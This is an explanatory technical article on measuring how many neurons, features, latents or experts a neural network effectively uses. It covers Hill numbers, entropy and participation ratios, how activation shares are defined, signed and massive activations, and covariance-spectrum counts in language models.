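# Measuring how many features or experts a neural network effectively uses

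## How unequal use is turned into a count

The effective count of a set of unequally used parts is the number of equally used parts that would be just as diverse. Ecologists developed such counts to compare communities of species, and economists and political scientists apply the same formulas to firms and parties. In an artificial neural network, similarly, a small fraction of the components may account for most of the activity. If 50 of a layer's 4,000 neurons carry nearly all its activity, a count of 4,000 would overstate how many neurons the layer effectively uses, but a count of 50 would leave out the small contribution of the other 3,950. An effective count is a single figure that depends on how much each neuron is used.

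### Neurons, features, latents and experts

A neural network computes in layers. For each input, every neuron in a layer produces a number called its activation. A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or an edge in an image. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with a single neuron. The further the activations reach along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only a little, so a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are active at once. This is called superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe it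 as a form of compression that makes room for more features but causes interference between them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train to separate the overlapping directions. It rewrites each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which usually holds several times more directions than the layer has neurons. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the weights in this sum, so most of these weights are zero on any one input. Each learned direction is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the network.

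A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer contains several parallel subnetworks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small learned function called the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores.

The arithmetic problem is the same whether the units being counted are neurons, features, latents or experts. Each unit has a share, which is a non-negative fraction of the total use, and the shares sum to 1. The task is to turn the list of shares into one number.

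### Why counting the used units fails

Counting the units with a share of use above zero ignores how much each one is used. In a layer of six units where one has half of all the use and the other five have a tenth each, this count is six. It would still be six if each of those five had been active only once in a million inputs.

There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of individual great apes are human. The count of eight is correct, but it hides the fact that one species has almost completely displaced the rest. In *Entropy and Diversity*, Leinster (2020) thinks it is arguably more accurate to say that there is effectively one species.

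A common fix is to count only units whose share exceeds some threshold. In the six-unit layer, any threshold below 0.1 gives six, and any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 gives one. No threshold gives a number in between, although the layer's effective use is somewhere between one unit and six. When shares are spread smoothly, as they tend to be with thousands of units, the count changes gradually with the threshold, and the shares don't determine which threshold to use.

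The plain count is also unstable. Adding a seventh unit with a share of 0.0001 to the layer, and scaling the other shares down to make room, raises the count from 6 to 7. A good measure should barely change, and those below rise only slightly, one from 4.472 to 4.476 and another from 3.333 to 3.334.

### The Hill number

The standard solution starts from each unit's rarity, defined as 1/p for a unit with share p of the use. Leinster treats the diversity of a community as the average rarity of its individuals. In the six-unit layer, the unit with half the use has a rarity of 2, and the five units with a tenth each have a rarity of 10. Each rarity accounts for half of the use, so the count has to be some average of 2 and 10 with equal weights.

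There are several averages to choose from. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 10 is 6. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 10, is 4.47. The harmonic mean is 3.33. A single formula covers all of these:

D_q = (p_1^q + p_2^q + … + p_n^q)^(1/(1 − q))

This is the Hill number of order q. The sum runs over the units with a share above zero, and a higher q gives rarely used units less weight. At order 0, every term in the sum is 1, so the formula returns the number of those units, 6. At order 2, the sum is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30, and the count is 1/0.30 = 3.33. As q approaches infinity, the largest share dominates the sum, and the count approaches one divided by that share, here 1/0.5 = 2.

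If all n units have the same share, 1/n, the sum is n × n^(−q) = n^(1 − q), and raising it to the outer exponent gives n. Because this holds at every order q, the result can be read as a number of units.

| Order | Average of the rarities | Six-unit layer | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | arithmetic mean | 6 | species richness (ecology) |
| 1 | geometric mean | 4.47 | exponential of Shannon entropy; perplexity (information theory) |
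| 2 | harmonic mean | 3.33 | inverse Simpson index (ecology); Laakso–Taagepera index (political science); participation ratio (physics, neuroscience) |
| infinite | smallest rarity | 2 | Berger–Parker index (ecology) |

Order 1 needs separate treatment, because at q = 1 the exponent 1/(1 − q) is a division by zero. The limit exists all the same. Taking logarithms gives

ln D_q = ln(Σ p_i^q) / (1 − q)

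As q approaches 1, the sum approaches 1, so the numerator and the denominator both approach 0. L'Hôpital's rule then allows each to be replaced by its derivative with respect to q. The derivative of the numerator is (Σ p_i^q ln p_i) / (Σ p_i^q), which tends to Σ p_i ln p_i, and the derivative of the denominator is −1. Hence

ln D_1 = −Σ p_i ln p_i = H

where H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and D_1 = exp(H). For the six units, H = 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.498, and exp(1.498) = 4.47. The general formula closes in on this value from both sides: it gives 4.49 at q = 0.99 and 4.46 at q = 1.01.

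The order-1 count is based on entropy, which in base 2 is the average number of yes-or-no questions an ideal questioner needs to identify a unit drawn at random in proportion to use. For the six units it is 2.16, and 2 to the power 2.16 is again 4.47, since the choice of base cancels out. Leinster gives the example of written English, whose letters have an entropy of about 4.1 bits, the same as about 17 letters used equally often. For order 2, the sum of squared shares, 0.30, is the probability that two items of use drawn at random fall on the same unit. Its reciprocal, 3.33, is the expected number of pairs drawn until one matches.

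The counts in the table fall as the order rises, and for any set of shares they never rise with the order. *Beyond species-area curves* (Tung, Chave and Levin, 2026) gives a short proof. The Hill number of order q is one divided by the power mean of the shares with exponent q − 1, where each share is weighted by itself. A power mean never falls when its exponent rises, so its reciprocal never rises. The count stays constant across orders only when all the used units have equal shares. A large drop from one order to the next is therefore a sign that a few units dominate.

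### Where the formula came from

Alfréd Rényi published a family of generalised entropies in 1961, and the Hill numbers are their exponentials. Ecologists had been using the number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index (the sum of squared shares) as rival measures of diversity. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, related all three to Rényi's entropies and showed that they lead to estimates of the effective number of species that differ only in how much weight they give to rarer species.

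In 1965 the ecologist Robert MacArthur argued for using the exponential of entropy instead of entropy itself, but raw entropy remained one of the most common measures. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), Jost argued that entropy is an index of diversity rather than diversity itself, just as the radius of a sphere is an index of its volume. An engineer who put the radius into an equation that called for the volume would get dangerously wrong results.

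Jost also gave a method for converting any index into a count: find the number D of equally common species that would give the observed value. The Simpson index of D equally common species is 1/D, and the six units have a Simpson index of 0.30, so D is 3.33. The entropy of D equally common species is ln D, and the six units have an entropy of 1.498, so D is 4.47. Every index that depends on the shares only through the sum of their q-th powers converts to the same Hill number of order q, which is why so many differently named indices give the same few counts.

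The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Ramaciotti Morales, Lamarche-Perrin and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks*, point out that the Simpson index of ecology is the same as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of competition law, which measures how far a few firms dominate a market. The index rises as diversity falls, and only its reciprocal is a count. One minus the Simpson index is the Gini–Simpson index, which is 0.70 for the six units and is not a count either. The Gini coefficient of income inequality is a different quantity that measures only imbalance.

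### Replication, and why entropy lacks it

Suppose a second layer has six different units with the same shares as the first, and the two layers have equal total use. Together they have twelve units, two with a quarter of the use each and ten with a twentieth each. Any sensible count should now be twice the count for one layer. The Hill numbers of the combined set are 12, 8.94, 6.67 and 4 for orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity, exactly double those of one layer. This property is called the replication principle. It means that n equally large copies of a system, with no units in common, have n times the effective count of one copy.

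Doubling replaces each share p with two shares of p/2. Each term p^q in the sum becomes 2 × (p/2)^q, which is 2^(1 − q) × p^q, so the sum is multiplied by 2^(1 − q). Raising the sum to the power 1/(1 − q) turns that factor into 2, so the count doubles. At order 1, the entropy grows by ln 2, so its exponential doubles.

For the six units, entropy rises from 1.498 to 2.191, an increase of 46% rather than a doubling, and the percentage depends on the starting value. Jost compares communities of eight and sixteen equally common species, whose entropies are 3 and 4 bits. Measured by entropy, the second community is a third more diverse, although it has twice as many species.

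The distortion grows with the size of the system. In an example that Leinster adapts from Jost, a plague wipes out 90% of the million equally common species on a continent, and entropy falls by 17%. If a community of four equally common species loses one, entropy falls by 21%, so percentage change in entropy makes losing a quarter of the species look worse than losing 90%.

A second example from the same source shows that entropy can support contradictory claims. An oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on half of a group of 16 equal islands. No species lives on more than one island, and each island has an effective count of 4, so the group has 64. Entropy will fall from ln 64 to ln 32, which is 83% of its original value, so the company's lawyers argue that 83% of the diversity will survive. The doomed islands also have an entropy of ln 32, so the environmentalists' lawyers argue that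 83% of the diversity will be lost. With effective counts, both sides get 50%, because each half of the group has 32 of the 64.

Reporting the entropy of a network's activations before and after a change in training can mislead in the same way. A drop from 4.5 to 4.1 looks small, but the order-1 count has fallen from 90 units to 60.

Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues set out axioms for diversity measures, including that relabelling the types or adding an empty type does not change the result. Many formulas satisfy their basic axioms, but only the Hill numbers remain once they add replication. The rule about empty types matters in practice for networks because a sparse autoencoder may contain many latents that never activate, and these do not change the effective count.

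### What a share is made of

A Hill number is calculated from shares, so applying it to a neural network requires choosing how to measure each component's share of use. Ecologists can count animals, but the use of a neuron, latent or expert has no natural unit, and the choice of measure can change the result completely.

The same activations can give different counts depending on how use is defined. For example, unit A might be active on every input with strength 1, and unit B on one input in ten with strength 10. If use means how often a unit is active, A has ten elevenths of the use and the order-2 count is about 1.2. If use means total strength over all inputs, the two units have equal use and the count is 2. If use means total squared strength, B has ten elevenths of the use and the count is again about 1.2.

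Bereska and colleagues define a latent's share as its total absolute activation over a dataset, divided by the total for all latents. They reject squared activations because squaring gives too much weight to outliers, and they reject on-or-off counts because these ignore how strongly a latent activates. Those reasons apply to their particular purpose, and a study of experts might reasonably use the fraction of tokens that reach each expert, or the weights that the router gives them. Shares can also describe things other than components. Effective rank, for example, is the order-1 count of a matrix's normalised singular values. The term "participation ratio" also specifies only a formula, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which quantities went into it.

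Because all of these shares are relative, halving every activation in a layer doesn't change the effective count. The count also doesn't show which units are in use or whether some are near-duplicates of others. Leinster notes that ten equally common species of larch score as high as ten very different tree species.

### Which order to use

The ranking of two layers can depend on the order. A layer with four equally used units has a count of 4 at every order. The six-unit layer has a higher count at order 1 (4.47) but a lower one at order 2 (3.33), and the ranking switches at an order of about 1.35. Such reversals are common in field data. Leinster examined published counts for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf and found that the ranking depends on the order for at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs of sites.

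The choice of order matters more when there is a long tail of rarely used units, as there may well be in a large dictionary of latents. If the six units keep 90% of the use, in the same proportions as before, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 further units, the plain count rises to 1,006. For the same layer, the order-1 count is 10.6, the order-2 count is 4.1, and the infinite-order count is 2.2.

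Jost favours order 1 as the neutral point because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency, while lower orders give disproportionate weight to rare species and higher orders to common ones. Bereska and colleagues also choose order 1, citing four properties of Shannon entropy: it adds up over independent sets of features, changes smoothly, is greatest when all features are equal, and equals the shortest average code length. Rényi's entropies of every positive order share the first three properties, so these don't favour order 1. One of Rényi's aims in 1961 was to show that Shannon entropy is not the only entropy that adds up over independent sets.

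The code-length interpretation is specific to Shannon entropy, and so is a rule about groups. If the units fall into groups, the total entropy equals the entropy of the groups' shares of total use plus the average entropy within the groups, weighted by those shares. Leinster proves, following the mathematician Dmitry Faddeev, that Shannon entropy is the only continuous measure with this property, up to a constant factor. This is a good reason to prefer order 1 for comparing whole systems with their parts. Order 2, however, is simple to compute and hardly affected by a long tail.

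Plotting the count against the order, in what ecologists call a diversity profile, avoids having to choose a single order and makes it harder to pick the one that suits a conclusion. For cases that need a single figure, Tung and colleagues repeat Hill's advice against "peculiar" orders and recommend ones that have an interpretation, which in practice means 0, 1, 2 or infinity.

### Per-input and pooled counts

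An effective count can be computed for each input or token and then averaged, which gives a per-input count. It can also be computed from shares added up over the whole dataset, which gives a pooled count.

The per-input count measures how many features the network uses at once, and the pooled count measures how many it uses over the whole dataset. They can differ by as much as the number of units allows. Suppose a network has 100 features, and each is the only active feature on 1% of inputs. The per-input count is 1, but the pooled count is 100 because all the features have equal shares over the dataset.

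The shares in the six-unit layer could come from two extreme cases. Every input might activate all six units in the proportions 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, in which case the order-1 count is 4.47 both per input and pooled across inputs. Or each input might activate a single unit, with the large unit active on half of the inputs and each small one on a tenth. The pooled count is then still 4.47, but the per-input count is 1.

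Ecologists make the same distinction between the diversity of single communities (alpha) and the diversity of a whole region (gamma). Jost shows that at order 1, alpha is the exponential of the communities' average entropy, and multiplying it by a third quantity, beta, gives the pooled count, gamma. Beta is 1 when all communities are identical, and it equals the number of communities when they are equally large and share no species. For the 100 solitary features, alpha is 1 and beta is 100, so gamma is 100. A beta of 100 here means that the inputs fall into 100 kinds with no features in common.

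When counts are averaged over inputs, the result depends on whether the average is taken before or after the exponential. Suppose two inputs have equal total use. The first activates only unit A, and the second activates 100 units equally, including A. Their counts are 1 and 100, which average 50.5. The pooled order-1 count is only 19.4, because A now has just over half of all the use. The average can't sensibly be treated as part of the count for the whole dataset when it exceeds that count. Averaging the two entropies first and then taking the exponential gives 10, and Jost shows that an alpha count computed this way can never exceed the pooled one. Some studies of networks average the counts directly, so their per-input averages can exceed the pooled count.

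Comparisons between the two levels are also misleading if they use raw entropy. Jost imagines one bird community in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared. The average community holds 50 of the 100 species, so the ratio of effective counts is 0.5. The ratio of entropies is 0.85, which wrongly suggests that the communities are very similar. The Gini–Simpson index has the same problem in real data. For butterflies in the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest, where the species are very different, the ratio of raw indices is 0.95 and the ratio of effective counts is 0.59, not far above the minimum of 0.5.

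At order 2, researchers have proposed several ways to average the Gini–Simpson index over communities of unequal size, but none keeps all the properties of the Shannon case. Jost advises against using the index for such comparisons when the weights are unequal. Inputs to a network often have unequal weights, since some produce far more total activation than others. Scaling each input's shares to sum to 1 before pooling removes the inequality but changes what the pooled count measures, because an input that produces little activation then contributes as much as one that produces a lot.

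In a mixture-of-experts layer, the design limits the per-input count. If a layer has 64 experts and the router runs two of them for each token, the per-input count cannot exceed 2. A router that sends every token to the same two experts and a router that spreads tokens evenly over all 64 can both have a per-input count of 2, but their pooled counts are 2 and 64 respectively.

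## Signed neuron activations: what should count as use

A Hill number requires shares that are non-negative and sum to 1, but many neurons can have negative activations. For example, if three neurons have activations of 4, −4 and 2, the total is 2, and dividing by it gives shares of 2, −2 and 1. These sum to 1, but their squares sum to 9, so the order-2 formula returns 1/9, or about 0.11 neurons, although all three are active. The order-1 formula is undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm. If the third activation were 0, the total would also be 0, and the shares could not be calculated.

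Absolute values and squares both remove the sign, with different results:

| Shares made from | Shares | Order-1 count | Order-2 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw activations | 2, −2, 1 | undefined | 0.11 |
| absolute values | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| squares | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 2.62 | 2.45 |

Squaring activations widens the gaps between neurons' shares. If one neuron is ten times as active as another, its share is ten times as large with absolute values and a hundred times as large with squares. With squared activations, the order-2 count is (Σa²)² / Σa⁴ because it squares the shares again, so the largest activations influence it very strongly.

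Squaring still has a geometric justification. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared activations add up to the squared length of the activation vector, often called its energy, so each share is a fraction of that energy. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies an energy-based order-2 count to the neurons of a 2-billion-parameter language model and reports roughly 1,000 effective dimensions in the middle layers.

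Similar names can refer to different quantities. The "inverse participation ratio" in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) is the sum of the fourth powers of a unit vector's entries. It rises with concentration, and its reciprocal is the order-2 count with the squared entries as shares. The "per neuron participation ratio" in *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) counts frequencies, not neurons, because its shares are the power that a single neuron carries at each frequency.

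### Use over a whole dataset

A pooled count requires one number for each neuron's use over many inputs. The sign has to be removed before averaging, because otherwise a neuron that alternates between +1 and −1 would average to zero and look unused. Mean absolute value, mean square, variance and firing frequency avoid this problem, but they rank neurons differently.

Suppose a layer has three neurons. One alternates between +1 and −1, one is always at 5, and one is at 20 on 1% of inputs and at 0 on the rest. Their shares of use are:

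| Measure of use | Alternating | Constant | Rare but strong | Order-2 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean absolute value | 16% | 81% | 3% | 1.48 |
| mean square | 3% | 83% | 13% | 1.40 |
| variance | 20% | 0% | 80% | 1.47 |
| frequency of positive activation | 33% | 66% | 1% | 1.82 |

Absolute value and variance give almost the same count, even though the constant neuron has no share under variance and most of the use under every other measure. Its activation carries no information about the input. Firing frequency gives the rare neuron almost no weight, however strongly it fires, and leaves out half the activity of the alternating neuron.

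Whether a constant neuron should count depends on the question. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports an experiment on the dominant channel of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where a channel is one coordinate of the vector passed from layer to layer. Deleting this channel at the input to the part of each layer that mixes information between tokens raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, from 15.66 to 448.70. Replacing the channel with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. The model therefore depends heavily on the channel's average value and very little on its variation. Squared activations would give this channel a large share, which matches the deletion result, while variance would understate how much the model depends on it. If the question is which channels distinguish one token from another, the replacement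 result is more relevant, and squared activations would overstate the channel's role.

### Positive activations in SwiGLU networks

Counting the neurons with positive activations makes sense for the older ReLU function, which turns every negative value into zero. Many current language models use SwiGLU instead. Each SwiGLU neuron computes two numbers from its input, a gate value g and a linear value u, and its activation is Swish(g) × u. Swish(g) is close to zero for very negative g and close to g for large positive g, with a dip to about −0.28 in between. The neuron multiplies its activation by a vector of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream, the running sum that carries information through the network.

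Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a strong activation can have either sign. When the gate value is large and positive, the neuron adds its output vector to the stream if u is positive and subtracts it if u is negative. They also note that reversing the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. This reversal does change the sign of its activation, so the number of positive activations depends on an arbitrary convention. For example, (4, −4, 2) has two positive entries, but an equivalent network could have activations of (4, 4, 2) or (−4, −4, −2), with three or none.

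Tu, Xue and Shi (2025), in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, treat SwiGLU as similar to ReLU and count how often each neuron's value is positive, then use these counts to compare the neurons that respond to prompts in different languages. Each comparison is within one model, so the sign convention is the same on both sides, but the counts can still miss a neuron that contributes through negative values.

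*Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a neuron as active when the gate factor alone exceeds zero, which avoids the convention. The symmetry doesn't affect the gate, so this test gives the same answer for equivalent networks. However, it ignores the linear value u, so it counts a neuron with an open gate as active even when u is zero and the neuron contributes nothing. It also counts every neuron with a negative gate value as inactive.

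*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether negative gate values matter. The researchers selected neurons whose gate values were distributed far from a bell curve and set only the negative values to zero before the Swish function. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. At 1%, the models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To match the rise in perplexity from that 1%, the researchers had to alter about 35% of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions in Llama and about 50% in Mistral.

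These results are evidence against positive-only measures, but they also pose a problem for magnitude-based shares. Since Swish never falls below about −0.28, a negative gate value usually produces a small activation, which gets a small absolute share and an even smaller squared share. Magnitude-based shares can therefore understate the role of a neuron that matters a great deal to grammar.

The size of an activation is also partly a convention. Doubling a SwiGLU neuron's linear input weights and halving its output weights doubles the activation but leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to the third neuron turns (4, −4, 2) into (4, −4, 4), and the count rises from 2.78 to 3. Multiplying each absolute activation by the length of the neuron's output weight vector gives the length of what the neuron adds to the residual stream, which neither this rescaling nor reversing the signs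 changes.

### Activation thresholds

Counts based on a fixed activation threshold also depend on how each neuron is scaled. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) counts a neuron as active on an input when its absolute activation exceeds a small cutoff, which treats both signs alike. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a mean activation above 0.01 after ReLU. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number can move its activation across a fixed cutoff without changing the network's output.

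The threshold in the reinforcement-learning study also missed a large difference between agents that had mastered the task and agents that were stuck. One layer had 64 active neurons in both groups, but its participation ratio, computed from the covariance of the activations, was about 11 for the agents that had mastered the task and 31 for the stuck agents. This ratio counts the directions in which the activations vary, so it also reflects correlations between neurons, which no threshold on single neurons can detect.

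### Why the Gini index is not a count

Signal-processing researchers have long compared formulas that measure how unevenly signed values are distributed. They call a vector sparse if a few entries hold most of the energy. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen such measures against six criteria, four of which the economist Hugh Dalton had proposed for inequality of wealth. All six criteria apply to absolute values. The table shows how the change each criterion describes affects the vector (4, 4, 2), which starts with a Gini index of 0.13 and an order-2 count of 2.78.

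| Criterion | Change | Sparsity should | Gini index | Order-2 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | move 0.5 from a 4 to the 2 | fall | 0.10 | 2.90 |
| Scaling | multiply everything by 10 | stay the same | 0.13 | 2.78 |
| Rising Tide | add 1 to everything | fall | 0.10 | 2.86 |
| Cloning | add a copy of the whole vector | stay the same | 0.13 | 5.56 |
| Bill Gates | raise one 4 to 14 | rise | 0.40 | 1.85 |
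| Babies | add a zero | rise | 0.35 | 2.78 |

The Gini index is the average absolute difference between all pairs of entries, including each entry with itself, divided by twice the mean. It was the only one of the fifteen measures to pass all six tests. The Hoyer measure, which is based on the ratio of the sum of the entries to the square root of their sum of squares, failed only Cloning.

The Gini index cannot serve as a count because it satisfies Cloning. If three neurons are duplicated to make six with the same pattern of use, the index stays the same, but the replication principle requires a count to double. Babies creates a similar conflict, because adding a neuron that never activates makes the distribution more unequal but leaves an effective count unchanged.

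Even the result for Cloning depends on how the Gini index is normalised. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) lists the index as failing Cloning. The paper's formula gives 0.100 for (4, 4, 2) and 0.114 for (4, 4, 2, 4, 4, 2), while Hurley and Rickard's gives 0.133 for both.

The Gini index is also no longer the only measure known to pass all six. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, report that the PQ index does so too. In its simplest form, for a vector w with d entries, this index is

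I = 1 − Σ|w_i| / √(d × Σw_i²)

The PQ index I equals 1 − √(D_2/d), where D_2 is the order-2 count of absolute shares and d is the number of neurons. It therefore measures how far the effective count falls below the number of neurons. For (4, 4, 2), I is 1 − √(2.78/3), or 0.038. Multiplying d by (1 − I)² recovers the count, 2.78, but the Gini index and d are not enough to recover it.

### Two results worth checking

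Hurley and Rickard's comparison also bears on the choice between absolute values and squares. One of their measures, κ₄ = Σc⁴ / (Σc²)², is the reciprocal of the order-2 count of squared shares, and it fails the Robin Hood test. In their example, moving 0.01 from the middle entry of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest gives (0.31, 0.99, 2). This makes the amplitudes more even, so the count should rise, but it falls from 1.523 to 1.518.

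The transfer keeps the sum of the amplitudes fixed but reduces the total energy from 5.090 to 5.076. The largest entry still has an energy of 4, so its share rises from 78.6% to 78.8%. Squared shares therefore fail as a measure of how evenly amplitude is spread. With absolute shares, the same transfer raises the order-2 count from 2.139 to 2.145. Squared shares still work as a measure of how evenly energy is spread, because moving energy from a larger entry to a smaller one raises the count.

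The second result concerns ℓ²/ℓ¹, the square root of the sum of squares divided by the sum of the absolute values. Its square is the reciprocal of the order-2 count of absolute shares. The ratio appears to satisfy Rising Tide, which requires it to fall when the same positive amount is added to every entry, although Hurley and Rickard list it as failing. On their own test vectors, it falls from 0.657 for (1, 3, 5) to 0.637 for (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), which adds 0.5 to each entry.

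The general case follows from a short calculation. Let s₁ be the sum of N non-negative entries and s₂ the sum of their squares. Adding a positive constant α to every entry lowers ℓ²/ℓ¹ exactly when

(s₁² − N s₂)(2αs₁ + Nα²) < 0

The second factor is positive, and the first is negative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality unless all the entries are equal, which the criterion excludes. Hurley and Rickard's proof mistakenly omits the first factor in its last line of algebra. They use the same inequality correctly to show that the Hoyer measure passes, and for a fixed N the Hoyer measure rises whenever ℓ²/ℓ¹ does, so the two must pass or fail together. A lemma by Pastor and colleagues, which derives Rising Tide from more basic properties, supports the same conclusion.

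With this correction, the order-2 count of absolute shares meets every criterion except Cloning and Babies, which no count should meet. This is a good reason to use absolute values when the question is about amplitude.

### Massive activations

The choice between absolute values and squares matters most when a few channels have far larger activations than the rest. Researchers call these massive activations, and *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) measures them by the ratio of the largest absolute activation to the median. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found maximum absolute activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

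The residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 channels. Suppose one is at 8,000 and the other 1,535 are all at 10, a value chosen only for illustration. The large channel then has 99.8% of the energy, and squared shares give a count of 1.005 at order 2 and 1.03 at order 1. Absolute shares give 8.5 at order 2 and 236 at order 1. Without the large channel, all four counts would be 1,535. With two channels at 8,000, the order-2 count of squared shares would be about 2.

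When a count of this kind is low, the other channels may still be in use. Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions account for nearly all the variance in the middle layers, and that this concentration coincides with the very large activations. Yet simple classifiers trained on the same layers could identify a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with high accuracy.

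Massive activations usually occur on only a few tokens, often just the first, but pooling over a dataset doesn't necessarily dilute them. If the channel in the example reaches 8,000 on one token in a thousand and stays at 10 on the rest, the order-2 count is 11.5 when computed from mean squared activations and 1,535, out of a possible 1,536, when computed from mean absolute activations.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced how these values arise in LLaMA-3.2-1B. An early feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer block that contains the SwiGLU neurons) produces them when one input channel is large enough. In one example, that channel was 8.8 on the first token, while no other channel exceeded 2 in absolute value. The layer turns inputs like this into activations of up to about 400, which the residual stream carries through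 the middle of the network.

Mao and colleagues measured how many of the layer's 8,192 neurons take part in this step. From the weights, they calculated how strongly each neuron responds when a given input channel becomes very large, then took the entropy of the squared shares. For the channel that triggers massive activations, one neuron has a share of 0.9998, which gives an order-1 count of 1.002. This count is accurate here because that neuron produces almost the entire output. The average entropy over all 2,048 input channels corresponds to a count of about 447.

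Researchers disagree about whether massive activations serve a purpose. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, to test whether the outliers would disappear. They formed again inside the protected channel, and pressure to make that channel sparse made them stronger. *S2D* (2026) argues instead that the extreme sizes are mostly a side effect of the training algorithm, and cites experiments in which a change in training removed them without hurting performance. The two positions are partly compatible, because a trained model can depend on a large channel, as the deletion experiment shows, even if a differently trained model would do just as well without one.

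### Dependence on the neuron axes

Any count of neurons also depends on the axes, so the same vector can give different counts. The vector (4, −4, 2) has a length of 6. Rotating the axes so that one points along the vector changes its coordinates to (6, 0, 0), and the count is 1. Another rotation makes all three coordinates 3.46, and the count is 3.

In the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, the neuron axes are special because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides some evidence that these axes also carry meaning. The paper studies transcoders, which are models trained to imitate such a layer using many sparse features. Many of the learned features closely matched single neurons. For these features, the neuron's activation alone predicted when the feature would be active with a median score of at least 0.977,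 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A feature could match either the positive or the negative side of a neuron, which is another reason to keep both signs.

The case for counting along the axes of the residual stream is weaker, because later weights could undo a rotation, but the training algorithm can still favour those axes. Adam, the most widely used family of training algorithms, adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates. In an experiment on a small matrix problem, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) started training from the same point in several rotated coordinate systems. Ordinary gradient descent reached the same solution each time, to within rounding error. Under Adam, a general rotation changed the solution by about a third of its size, while reordering the axes or flipping their signs had no effect. Similarly,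 counts based on absolute or squared shares stay the same under reordering and sign flips but can change under general rotations.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) links this property of Adam to the outliers. OrthoAdam, the paper's modified version of Adam, almost eliminated them and greatly reduced the kurtosis of the activations, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate. When activations average about zero, their kurtosis across channels is the number of channels divided by the order-2 count of squared shares. A kurtosis above 100, which *S2D* cites for models trained with Adam, would then mean an effective count below 1% of the channels. Much of that concentration may come from the training algorithm, so a low count in the residual stream is weak evidence about how many features the network represents. Counts based on the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix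 do not depend on the choice of axes, although large outliers can dominate them too.

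## Counting directions in Llama 3 from the covariance spectrum

A layer's activations over many inputs form a cloud of points. The cloud's longest axis is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The covariance spectrum is the list of variances along these axes. When directions are counted from this list, neurons that always rise and fall together count as one.

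### From activations to a participation ratio

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four inputs produce the activations (13, 7), (7, 1), (11, 3) and (9, 5). The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each neuron's mean over the inputs, here 10 and 4. The centred activations are (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).
2. For each pair of neurons, average the product of their centred activations over the inputs. This gives the covariance matrix. Each neuron has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4.
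3. Find the eigenvalues of the matrix, which are the variances along the axes of the cloud. The variance is 9 in the direction where both neurons rise together and 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as amounts of use and take the order-2 count of their shares.

With λ for the eigenvalues, the result is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = (9 + 1)² / (81 + 1) = 1.22

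The two neurons have equal variances, so an order-2 count of neurons by variance would be 2. The participation ratio is much lower because their activations are strongly correlated.

Rotating the coordinate axes doesn't change the cloud's shape, so the variances along the cloud's own axes stay the same. Rotating the axes in the example by 45 degrees gives a covariance matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The count of neurons by variance falls from 2 to 1.22, while the participation ratio remains 1.22.

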